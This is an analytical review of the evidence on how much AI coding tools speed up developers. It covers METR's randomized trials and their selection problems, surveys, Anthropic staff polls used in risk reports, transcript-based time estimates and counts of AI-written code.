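*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment on much simpler tasks, also found that people overestimated how much time AI would save. They predicted that a task would take 43 seconds with AI, but it took 86. Their predictions for working alone were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, so AI did save a little time here.

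People don't always overestimate the gain, though. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points to the Copilot experiment with the web server, where participants estimated a gain of about 35% but the measured gain was 56%. Subtracting 39 points from someone's estimate therefore won't reliably correct it, because the error depends on the task and perhaps on the person.

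### How well the result holds up

The most common statistical complaint is that sixteen developers are too few. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, went further and called the error bars "made up". He objected that each developer did both kinds of task, so working on one could affect the next, since the developer might get tired or get better at using the tool. In a drug trial, by contrast, one patient's pill does not affect another patient's recovery. Recht also objected that METR's equation gives every developer the same slowdown.

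His last point is less damaging than it sounds, because METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, so β still estimates an average effect even if AI helps some people and hinders others. The order of the tasks is a more serious problem. If developers chose to do the tasks without AI while they were fresh, the results would have made AI look worse than it was. No developers told METR they had done this, but Becker and colleagues admit they can't rule it out.

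The uncertainty of the result depends on whom it is meant to apply to. METR calculated its interval by treating the tasks as the units of evidence, which is defensible for a claim about these sixteen developers. For a claim about similar developers elsewhere, it makes more sense to treat the sixteen developers as the units. *Counting the Bandages* does this with a method suited to small samples and gets an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more. That interval just includes zero, so the data don't firmly establish a slowdown for such developers in general. But even this wider interval is far from the 20% to 39% savings that developers and experts had predicted.

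Many programmers first objected that the developers lacked practice with Cursor, which nine of the sixteen had never used. Willison, who had attributed the result mainly to a learning curve, published a reply from Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors. Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found gains among developers who had no more experience with their tools. Before the results came in, most outside reviewers had worried only about whether participants knew how to write prompts, and over 90% of participants did. He added that very experienced AI users might have become worse at working without AI, which would make their speedup look larger even if they were no faster with AI than before.

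The trial's data also count against a short learning curve as the explanation for the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the result.

The developer with more than 50 hours of practice had a speedup of about 25%, which had encouraged Willison. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including both developers reduces the estimated speedup for the most experienced group to roughly zero. Both estimates are weak evidence because they rest on one or two people. As Rush concedes, there may be skills that people pick up only after hundreds of hours, and the trial can't test for those.

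Other critics asked whether the developers had reported their times correctly, and what happened to the tasks they didn't finish. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, a split too even to suggest that they were avoiding either kind. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task turned out to be too hard. Becker and colleagues checked these and found no sign that the random assignment had influenced the decision, though this relied on their judgement. Another 27 tasks were finished but had not gone through review when the study ended. For these, METR filled in the average correction time, which was 15 minutes for tasks with AI and 9 for tasks without.

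Becker and colleagues then repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether such choices had produced the result.

| Version of the analysis | Time change |
|---|---|
| Main result | +19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomised by another method | +20% |
| Only developers who left no task unfinished | +21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported times | +25% |
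| Extreme assumptions about the tasks without a review | +14% and +23% |

The figure from screen recordings covers only some of the tasks, but reported times for those tasks give almost the same slowdown, 24%. None of these analyses shows a speedup. They all use the same sixteen developers, so they can show that METR's choices didn't create the result, but not that other developers would also have been slower.

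Another possibility is that developers did more with AI than the task required, in which case the extra time had some benefit. They did write more lines of code with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. But if this explanation were right, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less. Newman still thinks some of the lost time may have gone into more thorough work or a less tiring day. The trial did not measure the value of the work, so this remains possible.

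### What people have made of it

The trial is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 did not give these maintainers the large time savings they expected on projects they knew well. Its best estimate is that the tools slowed them down. It also shows that skilled people can use AI for weeks and still misjudge whether it is saving them time.

Many people have cited the trial as evidence that AI makes programmers slower in general. Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence of this for most developers, and that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Their explanations for the slowdown include the projects' size, age and strict standards, so there is good reason to expect a different result elsewhere. Newman mentions a 2024 study in which developers with older AI tools completed 26% more tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced.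 That study counted finished tasks instead of measuring time, so the two results can't be compared directly, but it covered a wider range of projects.

The trial is even weaker evidence about AI laboratories, although METR ran it partly to learn when AI might start speeding up AI research. Newman notes that some laboratory work, such as writing the code for a small training experiment, suits AI much better than changing a million-line project does. Laboratory staff may also be better at using their own company's tools. But they could be misjudging their own speed, as METR's participants did.

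The result is also dated, as METR (2026) acknowledges. The developers worked closely with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, usually checking each change as it came. The jsdom maintainer already thought in 2025 that he could save more time by giving several agents a task each and reviewing their work as they finished, which he had not tried during the trial.

Even for early 2025, the trial may have missed some of the work on which AI helped most. One participant, who worked on the code for the online forum LessWrong, later described leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were hard to describe as two-hour tasks.

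## Why repeating the trial became difficult

The LessWrong developer who kept some tasks out of the first trial was an early example of a problem that later undermined METR's method. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment to track how AI's effect was changing. By February 2026, it had concluded that the results couldn't show this reliably, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

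### The second experiment

METR kept much the same design, again choosing at random whether developers could use AI for each task. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who worked in 143 repositories and had a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. Many open-source developers had meanwhile taken up coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

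| Group | Time change with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the new intervals include zero, but the change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. If the +19% and the −18% came from two unrelated groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the second leaves out six of the original sixteen developers, and the ten who returned were still willing to do about half their tasks without AI.

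The new developers' result is even harder to compare with the first trial, because both the people and the projects were different. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis of the first trial, estimates how far repeated trials might differ if the effect of AI varied between groups of developers as much as effects vary across trials in medicine and economics. Developers using AI could then take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, even if the tools stayed the same. That range relies on variation from other fields, and programmers may differ less. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the change from +19% to −4% as a measure of progress in AI.

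### Who and what went missing

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for a selection effect, the distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. METR found that a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR offered to pay them to work on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help update the figures but was torn, because "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

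METR reasons that people who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse to take part, so the experiment probably lost those who would have shown the largest time savings. This is plausible but not certain, because developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them, and some may refuse just because they enjoy using AI.

The pay cut probably made the problem worse. Suppose a developer values an hour at $100 and has a task that takes one hour with AI. If AI doubles the developer's speed, the task takes two hours by hand. The experiment gives the developer an even chance of working with or without AI, so the task takes an hour and a half on average, for which METR pays $75 at $50 an hour. The extra half-hour costs the developer $50, so it is worth joining. If AI instead makes the developer five times as fast, the average rises to three hours and the payment to $150, but the two extra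 hours cost $200, so the developer doesn't join. At the old rate of $150 an hour, the payment would have been $450 and the developer would have joined.

With these numbers, the lower rate keeps out everyone who works more than three times as fast with AI, while the higher rate keeps out nobody. METR judges from its interviews and surveys that rising expectations of AI did more to drive developers away than the pay cut did. But METR cut the pay while the tools were improving, so the data can't separate the two causes.

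Developers who took part also withheld some of their work. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes this to developers expecting AI to speed up the work they withheld. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The 30% to 50% figure doesn't show what share of their tasks developers withheld, but METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and a minority of tasks.

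Random assignment also can't prevent distortions that arise afterwards. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, about as many tasks had gone unfinished with AI as without it. If developers give up on tasks that take too long without AI, mostly the quicker ones remain, and working without AI looks faster than it is. METR's equation adjusts for tasks that developers expected to be long, but it can't adjust for tasks that took unexpectedly long and then dropped out of the data.

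Time was also hard to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends five minutes writing instructions, turns to other work for an hour, then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task now takes 15 minutes of the developer's attention, 75% less than by hand, but 75 minutes from start to finish, 25% more. Either could be the right measure, depending on whether the developer's time or the delivery date is the tighter constraint, but an average that mixes the two has no clear meaning. Becker and colleagues call the recorded times unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

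Some developers also told METR that with AI they might produce code of a different quality, or write a different amount of documentation and tests. Others said they chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, so the time saved might not match the value gained.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. This is reasonable if the missing people and tasks are the main problem, as METR believes, because both probably make the time saved look too small. The timing and quality problems could distort the result in either direction, so the conclusion depends on METR's judgement that they matter less.

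### How much a few missing tasks can hide

A developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. With AI, three of them would take 12 minutes each and the other seven would take 57 minutes each. If the developer withholds the first three from the trial, researchers can randomise only the other seven, and they will find a saving of 5% however many developers like this they recruit.

All ten tasks would take 36 + 399 = 435 minutes with AI instead of 600. The true saving is 27.5%, or a speedup of 1.38x, but the researchers measure a speedup of 1.05x. METR's equation, which averages proportional changes, would give a saving of about 40% for all ten tasks.

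The size of the error depends on facts about the missing tasks:

| Tasks withheld | Speedup on those tasks | Measured saving | True saving in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2x | 5% | 9.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 5x | 5% | 12.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 2x | 5% | 18.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 5x | 5% | 27.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 5x | 5% | 42.5% |

The measured saving is the same in every row. To calculate the true saving, METR would need to know how many tasks developers withheld and how much AI sped those tasks up, but an experiment can't measure AI's effect on tasks that never enter it. METR therefore calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025, though it still thinks AI likely helped developers more than before. METR correctly notes that the bias is limited because it affects a minority of tasks, but in this example, withholding three tasks in ten is enough to hide most of the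 saving.

The example also assumes that the developer would have done all ten tasks anyway. If the three missing ones are "Cadillac tasks", worth doing only because AI makes them quick, the 27.5% figure overstates the developer's gain.

### A minus sign that readers took the wrong way

METR's report describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time. The phrase literally describes a slowdown, but METR introduces the numbers as "some evidence for speedup" and gives the first trial's slowdown as a positive number.

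The wording seems to have misled Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026). *Vibe Coding*, their review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The estimate actually moved by 37 percentage points, from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving. The review's summary table lists the first trial as −19%, labelled a slowdown, and the follow-up as −18% for the original group. METR reported the first result as +19%, so the two minus signs have opposite meanings. The review includes METR's warning about selection effects, but a reader would think that a second trial had confirmed the first.

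Bowley objected to posts about an 18% productivity boost, which made the opposite mistake, but he overcorrected a little. He wrote that METR's article doesn't report such a boost, though it does report an 18% time saving for the returning developers, an unreliable estimate. He also wrote that developers now won't work without AI, whereas METR described a growing share who refuse and still had 57 developers who accepted. The posts he criticised also treated the time saving as a gain in output, but an 18% time saving would mean a 22% gain in output.

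### Differences between tasks and between developers

After METR released the data, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to see whether selection effects could plausibly be hiding a larger gain. TFD first analysed returning and new developers together and estimated that AI reduced task times by 6%.

TFD then divided the tasks according to the forecasts developers had made before learning whether they could use AI. AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, because if developers can tell to some extent which tasks AI will help with, withholding those tasks makes the measured average saving too small.

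The evidence is weak, however. TFD tried different ways of dividing the tasks and chose a threshold that made the difference larger, to see how large the effect of selection might be. The analysis also gives no confidence intervals, so the gap between 5% and 12% could be due to chance. And tasks with an expected saving of an hour include long tasks as well as those that suit AI, since an hour is two-thirds of a 90-minute task but a tenth of a ten-hour one.

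TFD measured differences between developers using a model that estimates an average effect and allows each developer's effect to differ from it. The average time saving was 7%, and the developer who gained most saved 25%, a speedup of 1.33x. Some developers report far larger gains, but the people who gain most may have refused to take part.

TFD's last step is a rough correction for the missing data. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, that AI saves seven percentage points more on the missing tasks (the gap between 5% and 12%), and that the missing developers resemble the one who saved 25%. Averaging the observed and assumed groups gives a saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large savings and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

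Even so, the true figure could be higher, because this method can only extend patterns found in the tasks that developers submitted. In the example with ten tasks, all seven submitted tasks show a 5% saving, and the data contain no sign that AI does the other three tasks five times as fast, so the same correction would give 5% again. TFD acknowledges that no calculation of this kind can make up for missing observations.

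### Testing one model against another

Bowley doubts that anyone can now run a practical controlled experiment, since everyone uses AI. METR was more hopeful and listed several possible designs, most with drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, and comparing developers instead of tasks makes an effect harder to detect. A third option is to give everyone the same task, but this is the kind of set exercise that METR had originally wanted to avoid.

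Researchers could also drop the control group, so that nobody has to work without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes estimating how long a task would take a person without AI, then timing people who do it with the latest tools. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would have taken 80 hours without AI in 2022. Testing each new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000. However, any error in the estimated time without AI distorts the measured speedup. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the reported speedup is twice the true one.

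In November 2026, METR tried another way around the problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud in which every participant used AI. They randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on new data. This task is closer to the work of an AI laboratory than most of the tasks in the earlier experiments.

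Participants had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speedup of about 1.8x.

The design addresses several of the problems that spoiled the second experiment. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't withhold tasks because the researchers choose the task. Limiting active human time also reduces confusion about how to count the hours when an agent is running, although it leaves out the waiting and computing power those extra hours involve.

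But the result comes from a single task that suits AI well. A script's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try a change, see whether it helped and try again. Much research has no such measure. The 1.8x also measures how quickly people reached a certain result, not how much better their final result was. Making a script faster usually gets harder once the obvious improvements are done, so someone could reach a given speed in half the time and still finish the day with a script only slightly faster than everyone else's.

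A comparison between two models also doesn't show how either compares with no AI. If people using Opus 4.6 do this task twice as fast as they would without AI, the speedup with Fable 5 is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6x. If Opus 4.6 slows them down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's first participants, the speedup with Fable 5 is 0.84 × 1.8, or about 1.5x. The pilot's result would be 1.8x in both cases. Repeating the test with each new model could show whether models are becoming more useful for this task, but someone would still have to do the task without AI to measure the total speedup.

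## How far surveys and transcript estimates can be trusted

Trials in which some people must work without AI have become expensive and hard to recruit for, so much of the evidence from 2026 comes from cheaper methods. Researchers ask people how much AI helps them, or use transcripts of agent sessions to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. Both methods rely on guesses about how the work would have gone without AI, and the 2025 trial showed that such guesses can be very wrong.

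### What 349 technical workers told METR

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, mostly academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders and managers (48). On average they had been programming for twelve years but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked about speed and value separately. When asked how much AI changes the time their tasks take, people gave a median answer of 3x. For value, METR asked them to think of whatever they, their team or their managers would find valuable. It then asked three questions: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these three questions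 fell between 1.4x and 2x.

Answers to the questions about time and value differed noticeably, although someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value without it. METR had also expected the question about copies to produce higher numbers, because several people sharing one person's job lose time coordinating, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Choosing a different one of these three nearly equivalent questions can therefore move the median by around 40%.

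METR had expected the speed uplift to exceed the value uplift, since people use AI for quick tasks that aren't worth much, but it was surprised that the gap was so small. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed uplift for the week would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if the website added very little value. The gap may have been small because respondents did few tasks like this, or because many of them answered every question from the same general impression.

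METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027. METR notes that the 1.3x fits what developers in its first trial expected at about that time, although AI slowed them down. The match suggests that people remember their earlier beliefs about AI fairly well, but it is not evidence that those beliefs were right.

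The sample is also far from random. METR recruited people through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, so people with strong views about AI may well be over-represented. METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each.

To catch careless answers, METR gave respondents points for contradictions, such as saying in one answer that AI helped them and in another that it hurt them. It removed ten of the original 359 respondents. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to far more than 100%, and only about a third of respondents had no flags. Most of the results barely depend on how strict the filter is, though the 3x median for speed can shift. These checks can't detect honest mistakes, because people who wrongly believe that AI has doubled their output will say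 so consistently.

METR also reviewed the answers of the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described things that METR doubted agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The last two had given too little information to judge. METR admits that this kind of review leaves a lot of room for bias. Errors are also most likely in extreme answers, so we can learn little from the review about the many people who answered 2x.

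METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their guesses. They may also have corrected too far, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

The gain that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.5x to about 4x in seven months. Some of this increase must reflect better models, but the survey questions and respondents also changed.

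| Date and model | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | average 1.5x |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in more varied roles | median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | median about 4x |

In the first of these surveys, Anthropic (2025) found that its staff used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. The gain came mainly from producing more, since people reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of task. Some reported spending much more time, often because they had to debug or clean up Claude's code.

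The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, had two features that may have biased the answers in opposite directions. People chose from bands, and the highest was "more than 100% more done in the same time". Someone whose output had grown fivefold ticked the same box as someone whose output had slightly more than doubled, so the average couldn't fully reflect very large gains. The first question asked for the respondent's name, and Anthropic accepts that staff may have praised its product more because they weren't anonymous. It also accepts that people who were keen on Claude may have been more likely to reply. About half of the responses came from open posts in the company's chat channels. The rest came from the 31% who answered out of 207 people Anthropic messaged directly.

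The next two polls appear in system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about each new model and how it was tested. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 people, mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks before estimating their gains, which is much more effort than most surveys ask for. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added people from other roles. The median stayed at 2x, but the model may still have been better, because the group now included people who relied on Claude less. One answer can also shift the average a lot in such small groups. The gains for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

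The much larger poll of March 2026 produced the figure of about 4x, which compares people's output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI models. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, though it didn't say by how much. Its reasons were that many respondents may not have thought hard about the exact question or their own biases, and that METR had shown that developers can overestimate such gains.

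In April, Anthropic described checking several claims, made by staff in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had delivered a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people underrated, but this is still useful evidence about how a new model seems to people who have just started using it.

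Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the question behind the 4x figure or saying how long people spent answering it. It also objects that "productivity uplift" could mean very different things. The term could mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It could also mean researcher uplift, which is how many times faster everyone would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do equally well without AI. Someone could honestly answer 4x to the first question when the answer to the second was much lower.

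The author guessed, with low confidence, that researcher uplift was about 1.55x, and believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about it carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If the true figure were 4x, the author would have expected full automation of AI research much sooner. Anthropic has since described the question more fully, partly in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. That deals with the complaint about secrecy, but the disagreement is still between two kinds of informed guess, because the 1.55x is also a personal judgement.

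### When a survey has to rule out danger

Anthropic also uses staff surveys to decide whether a model has become dangerous, which may tempt people to give low answers. It asked the same 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then followed up with the five who had disagreed with the majority. It said they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. This became the main evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

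METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with this survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw almost none gave the same answer. The form began by telling staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a level that calls for stricter safeguards. It also labelled one table as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which might have pressed them to back down, though METR found no sign of strong pressure in summaries of those conversations. METR also considered 16 people too few, and after its 2025 trial it doubted that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

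METR also found an error in the count. Anthropic had recorded a "no" for one of the five, who had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and left the objection out of an updated version of its review. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and several months of public use of the model, not on the survey.

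Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and did not follow up on their answers. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. Not following up avoided the possible pressure that METR had worried about, but Anthropic still discounted answers it found too high, saying it suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents.

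Anthropic has not treated the productivity estimates as a firm limit either. One of its two conditions for ruling out this level of ability in Opus 4.5 was a median productivity gain below 3x. It set no such limit in advance for Opus 4.6, and by March the median was about 4x.

### Estimating the time saved from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, which shows what the person typed and what the agent did. A researcher at METR tried using these records to estimate time savings without relying on people's memories. The study covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, and worked as follows:

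1. One AI model, GPT-4o, shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions but kept the changes to the code.
2. Another model, GPT-5, worked out which requests had succeeded, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. The researcher told it to count nothing for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.
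3. The researcher counted the person's active time in ten-minute windows. A window counted if the person had typed at least one message in it, and it counted only once even if they were directing several agents.
4. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the active time gave a savings factor for each person and day.

For example, if someone types messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31, this counts as two ten-minute windows, or 20 minutes. If GPT-5 estimates that the work would have taken two hours by hand, the factor is 6x. The windows are a rough measure because a one-word reply can add ten minutes, while a long stretch of reading the agent's code without typing adds nothing.

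Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, after allowing for day-to-day variation, with a best estimate of 3.9x for the median person. One person reached 11.6x, nearly twice as much as anyone else. He used Claude Code for more than eleven hours on an average active day, often with ten or more terminal windows open, and usually had two or more agents running at once. In his most extreme session, he typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, a saving of 196x, but he probably would not have spent thirteen hours on it without the agent.

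To test GPT-5's estimates, the researcher compared them with 34 estimates by METR staff, 26 of which covered the staff's own sessions. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and they ranked the tasks fairly well. That is accurate enough to tell a 1x gain from a 10x gain, but not to tell 2x from 4x for one person.

The study's author calls the results a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gains, which are probably lower for several reasons. In the test sample, GPT-5 mostly estimated longer times than people did. It tended to count a task as successful if the user simply left, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid or repeated earlier work. Its estimates were also for a general software engineer, but METR's staff mostly work on things they specialise in and would have been faster.

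The method also counts the full time it would take to do "Cadillac tasks" by hand, even though people do these tasks only because AI makes them quick. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. Transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday. Someone who works 4x faster during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, has done 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, which is 2.5x overall.

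The bound is soft because people might save even more time on work outside Claude Code, such as research in a chat window. The author thought this unlikely for these seven people.

For a few days, several of the METR staff also estimated how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every estimate was lower than the one from their transcripts. So estimating from transcripts can give a higher figure than asking people does, though METR employees seem unusually cautious about claiming speedups.

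### How much to discount what people report

The gap between felt and measured time in the 2025 trial does not give a single correction for later self-reports, because it is just as reasonable to treat the gap as a ratio as it is to treat it as a difference of 39 points. A person who reports a 4x speedup is claiming to need 25% of the time. Adding 39 points makes this 64%, or a speedup of about 1.6x. As a ratio, tasks in the trial took 1.19 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.49, times as long as the developers believed, and dividing 4x by 1.49 gives a speedup of about 2.7x.

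| Reported speedup | After adding 39 points to the time | After dividing by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 10x | 2.0x | 6.7x |

The first method can never give more than about 2.6x, even for someone who reports that AI makes the work instant, so it can't be right for every task. The second assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claimed speedup, which nobody has tested. Applied to Anthropic's 4x, the two corrections give almost exactly the estimates that outside observers disagree over, Greenblatt's 1.6x and Kwa's 2.5x. The 2025 trial's result fits both corrections, so it can't settle that disagreement.

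There are still good reasons to discount self-reports somewhat. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments. Where METR and Anthropic could check the most striking claims, they mostly found smaller effects. Better tools also don't remove the reasons people gave for misjudging their speed in 2025, such as enjoying the work more.

But the size of that error may not carry over to other people. METR knows of only one study that compared self-reports with measurements for the same people on the same scale, its own trial. In the earlier Copilot experiment, people underestimated their gain. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI probably explains some of the difference between their results. METR's second experiment lost many of the developers who expected the most from AI, so nobody knows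 how wrong their estimates are.

Anthropic adds that its staff have learned what to give Claude. They told interviewers that they often did work themselves if it depended on unwritten knowledge of their team's code or would take less than ten minutes. METR's developers lost time under similar conditions. Anthropic's point is a fair one about how its staff work, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate, because METR's developers could also choose when to use AI and still lost time.

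Developers in the 2025 trial did one task at a time. METR's transcript study found larger savings on days when people ran more agents at once, so trials like the 2025 one may miss some of the gain. This link doesn't prove that running more agents causes the savings, and the extra tasks may be worth less.

Self-reports are therefore decent evidence that heavy users of current agents gain something, but poor evidence of how much. Even after the harsher correction, a reported 2x still implies a slight gain. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased about the value of someone's work. It also hopes to survey the same participants again and compare their answers with their earlier forecasts, though people could misjudge the gain in the same way both times.

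Asking people what they would give up to keep AI could be more revealing. METR's median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. But the question was hypothetical, some answers exceeded the respondent's entire estimated pay, and employers get most of the benefit of faster work. METR proposes asking again with a real chance that respondents will lose access for the month.

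## What counts of AI-written code show

Companies can avoid the guesswork in surveys and transcript studies by counting the code in their own repositories and reporting how much of it came from AI. These percentages have become the best-known numbers in the debate. They are decent evidence that programmers now leave much of the writing to AI, but they don't reliably show how much time this saves.

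### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant.

Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic, but after its September 2025 deadline. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic first reported more than 90% for its whole code base in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. That figure covers September 2026, a year after the deadline.

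Other companies were further behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI wrote 50% of new code at Google in early 2026. Agents drafted 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures can't be compared directly with Amodei's 90%, since a programmer may use AI heavily without having an agent draft the pull request. But they make it very unlikely that AI was writing 90% of all code by September 2025.

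| Who | When | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Sundar Pichai, chief executive) | October 2024 | over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| Microsoft (Satya Nadella, chief executive) | April 2025 | 20% to 30% | Code in some projects "written by software" |
| Google | early 2026 | 50% | New code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude |
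| Anthropic | September 2026 | over 90% | "Contributions" to the company's code |
| All GitHub users | September 2026 | over 40% | Pull requests that an agent drafted |

### How definitions change the percentage

Nadella probably meant new code when he spoke of code "inside of our repos". Taken literally, the phrase includes all the code Microsoft has kept from earlier decades, and AI could hardly have written a quarter of the total by 2025. "Written by software" is also vague, because programmers used ordinary programs to generate repetitive code long before language models existed.

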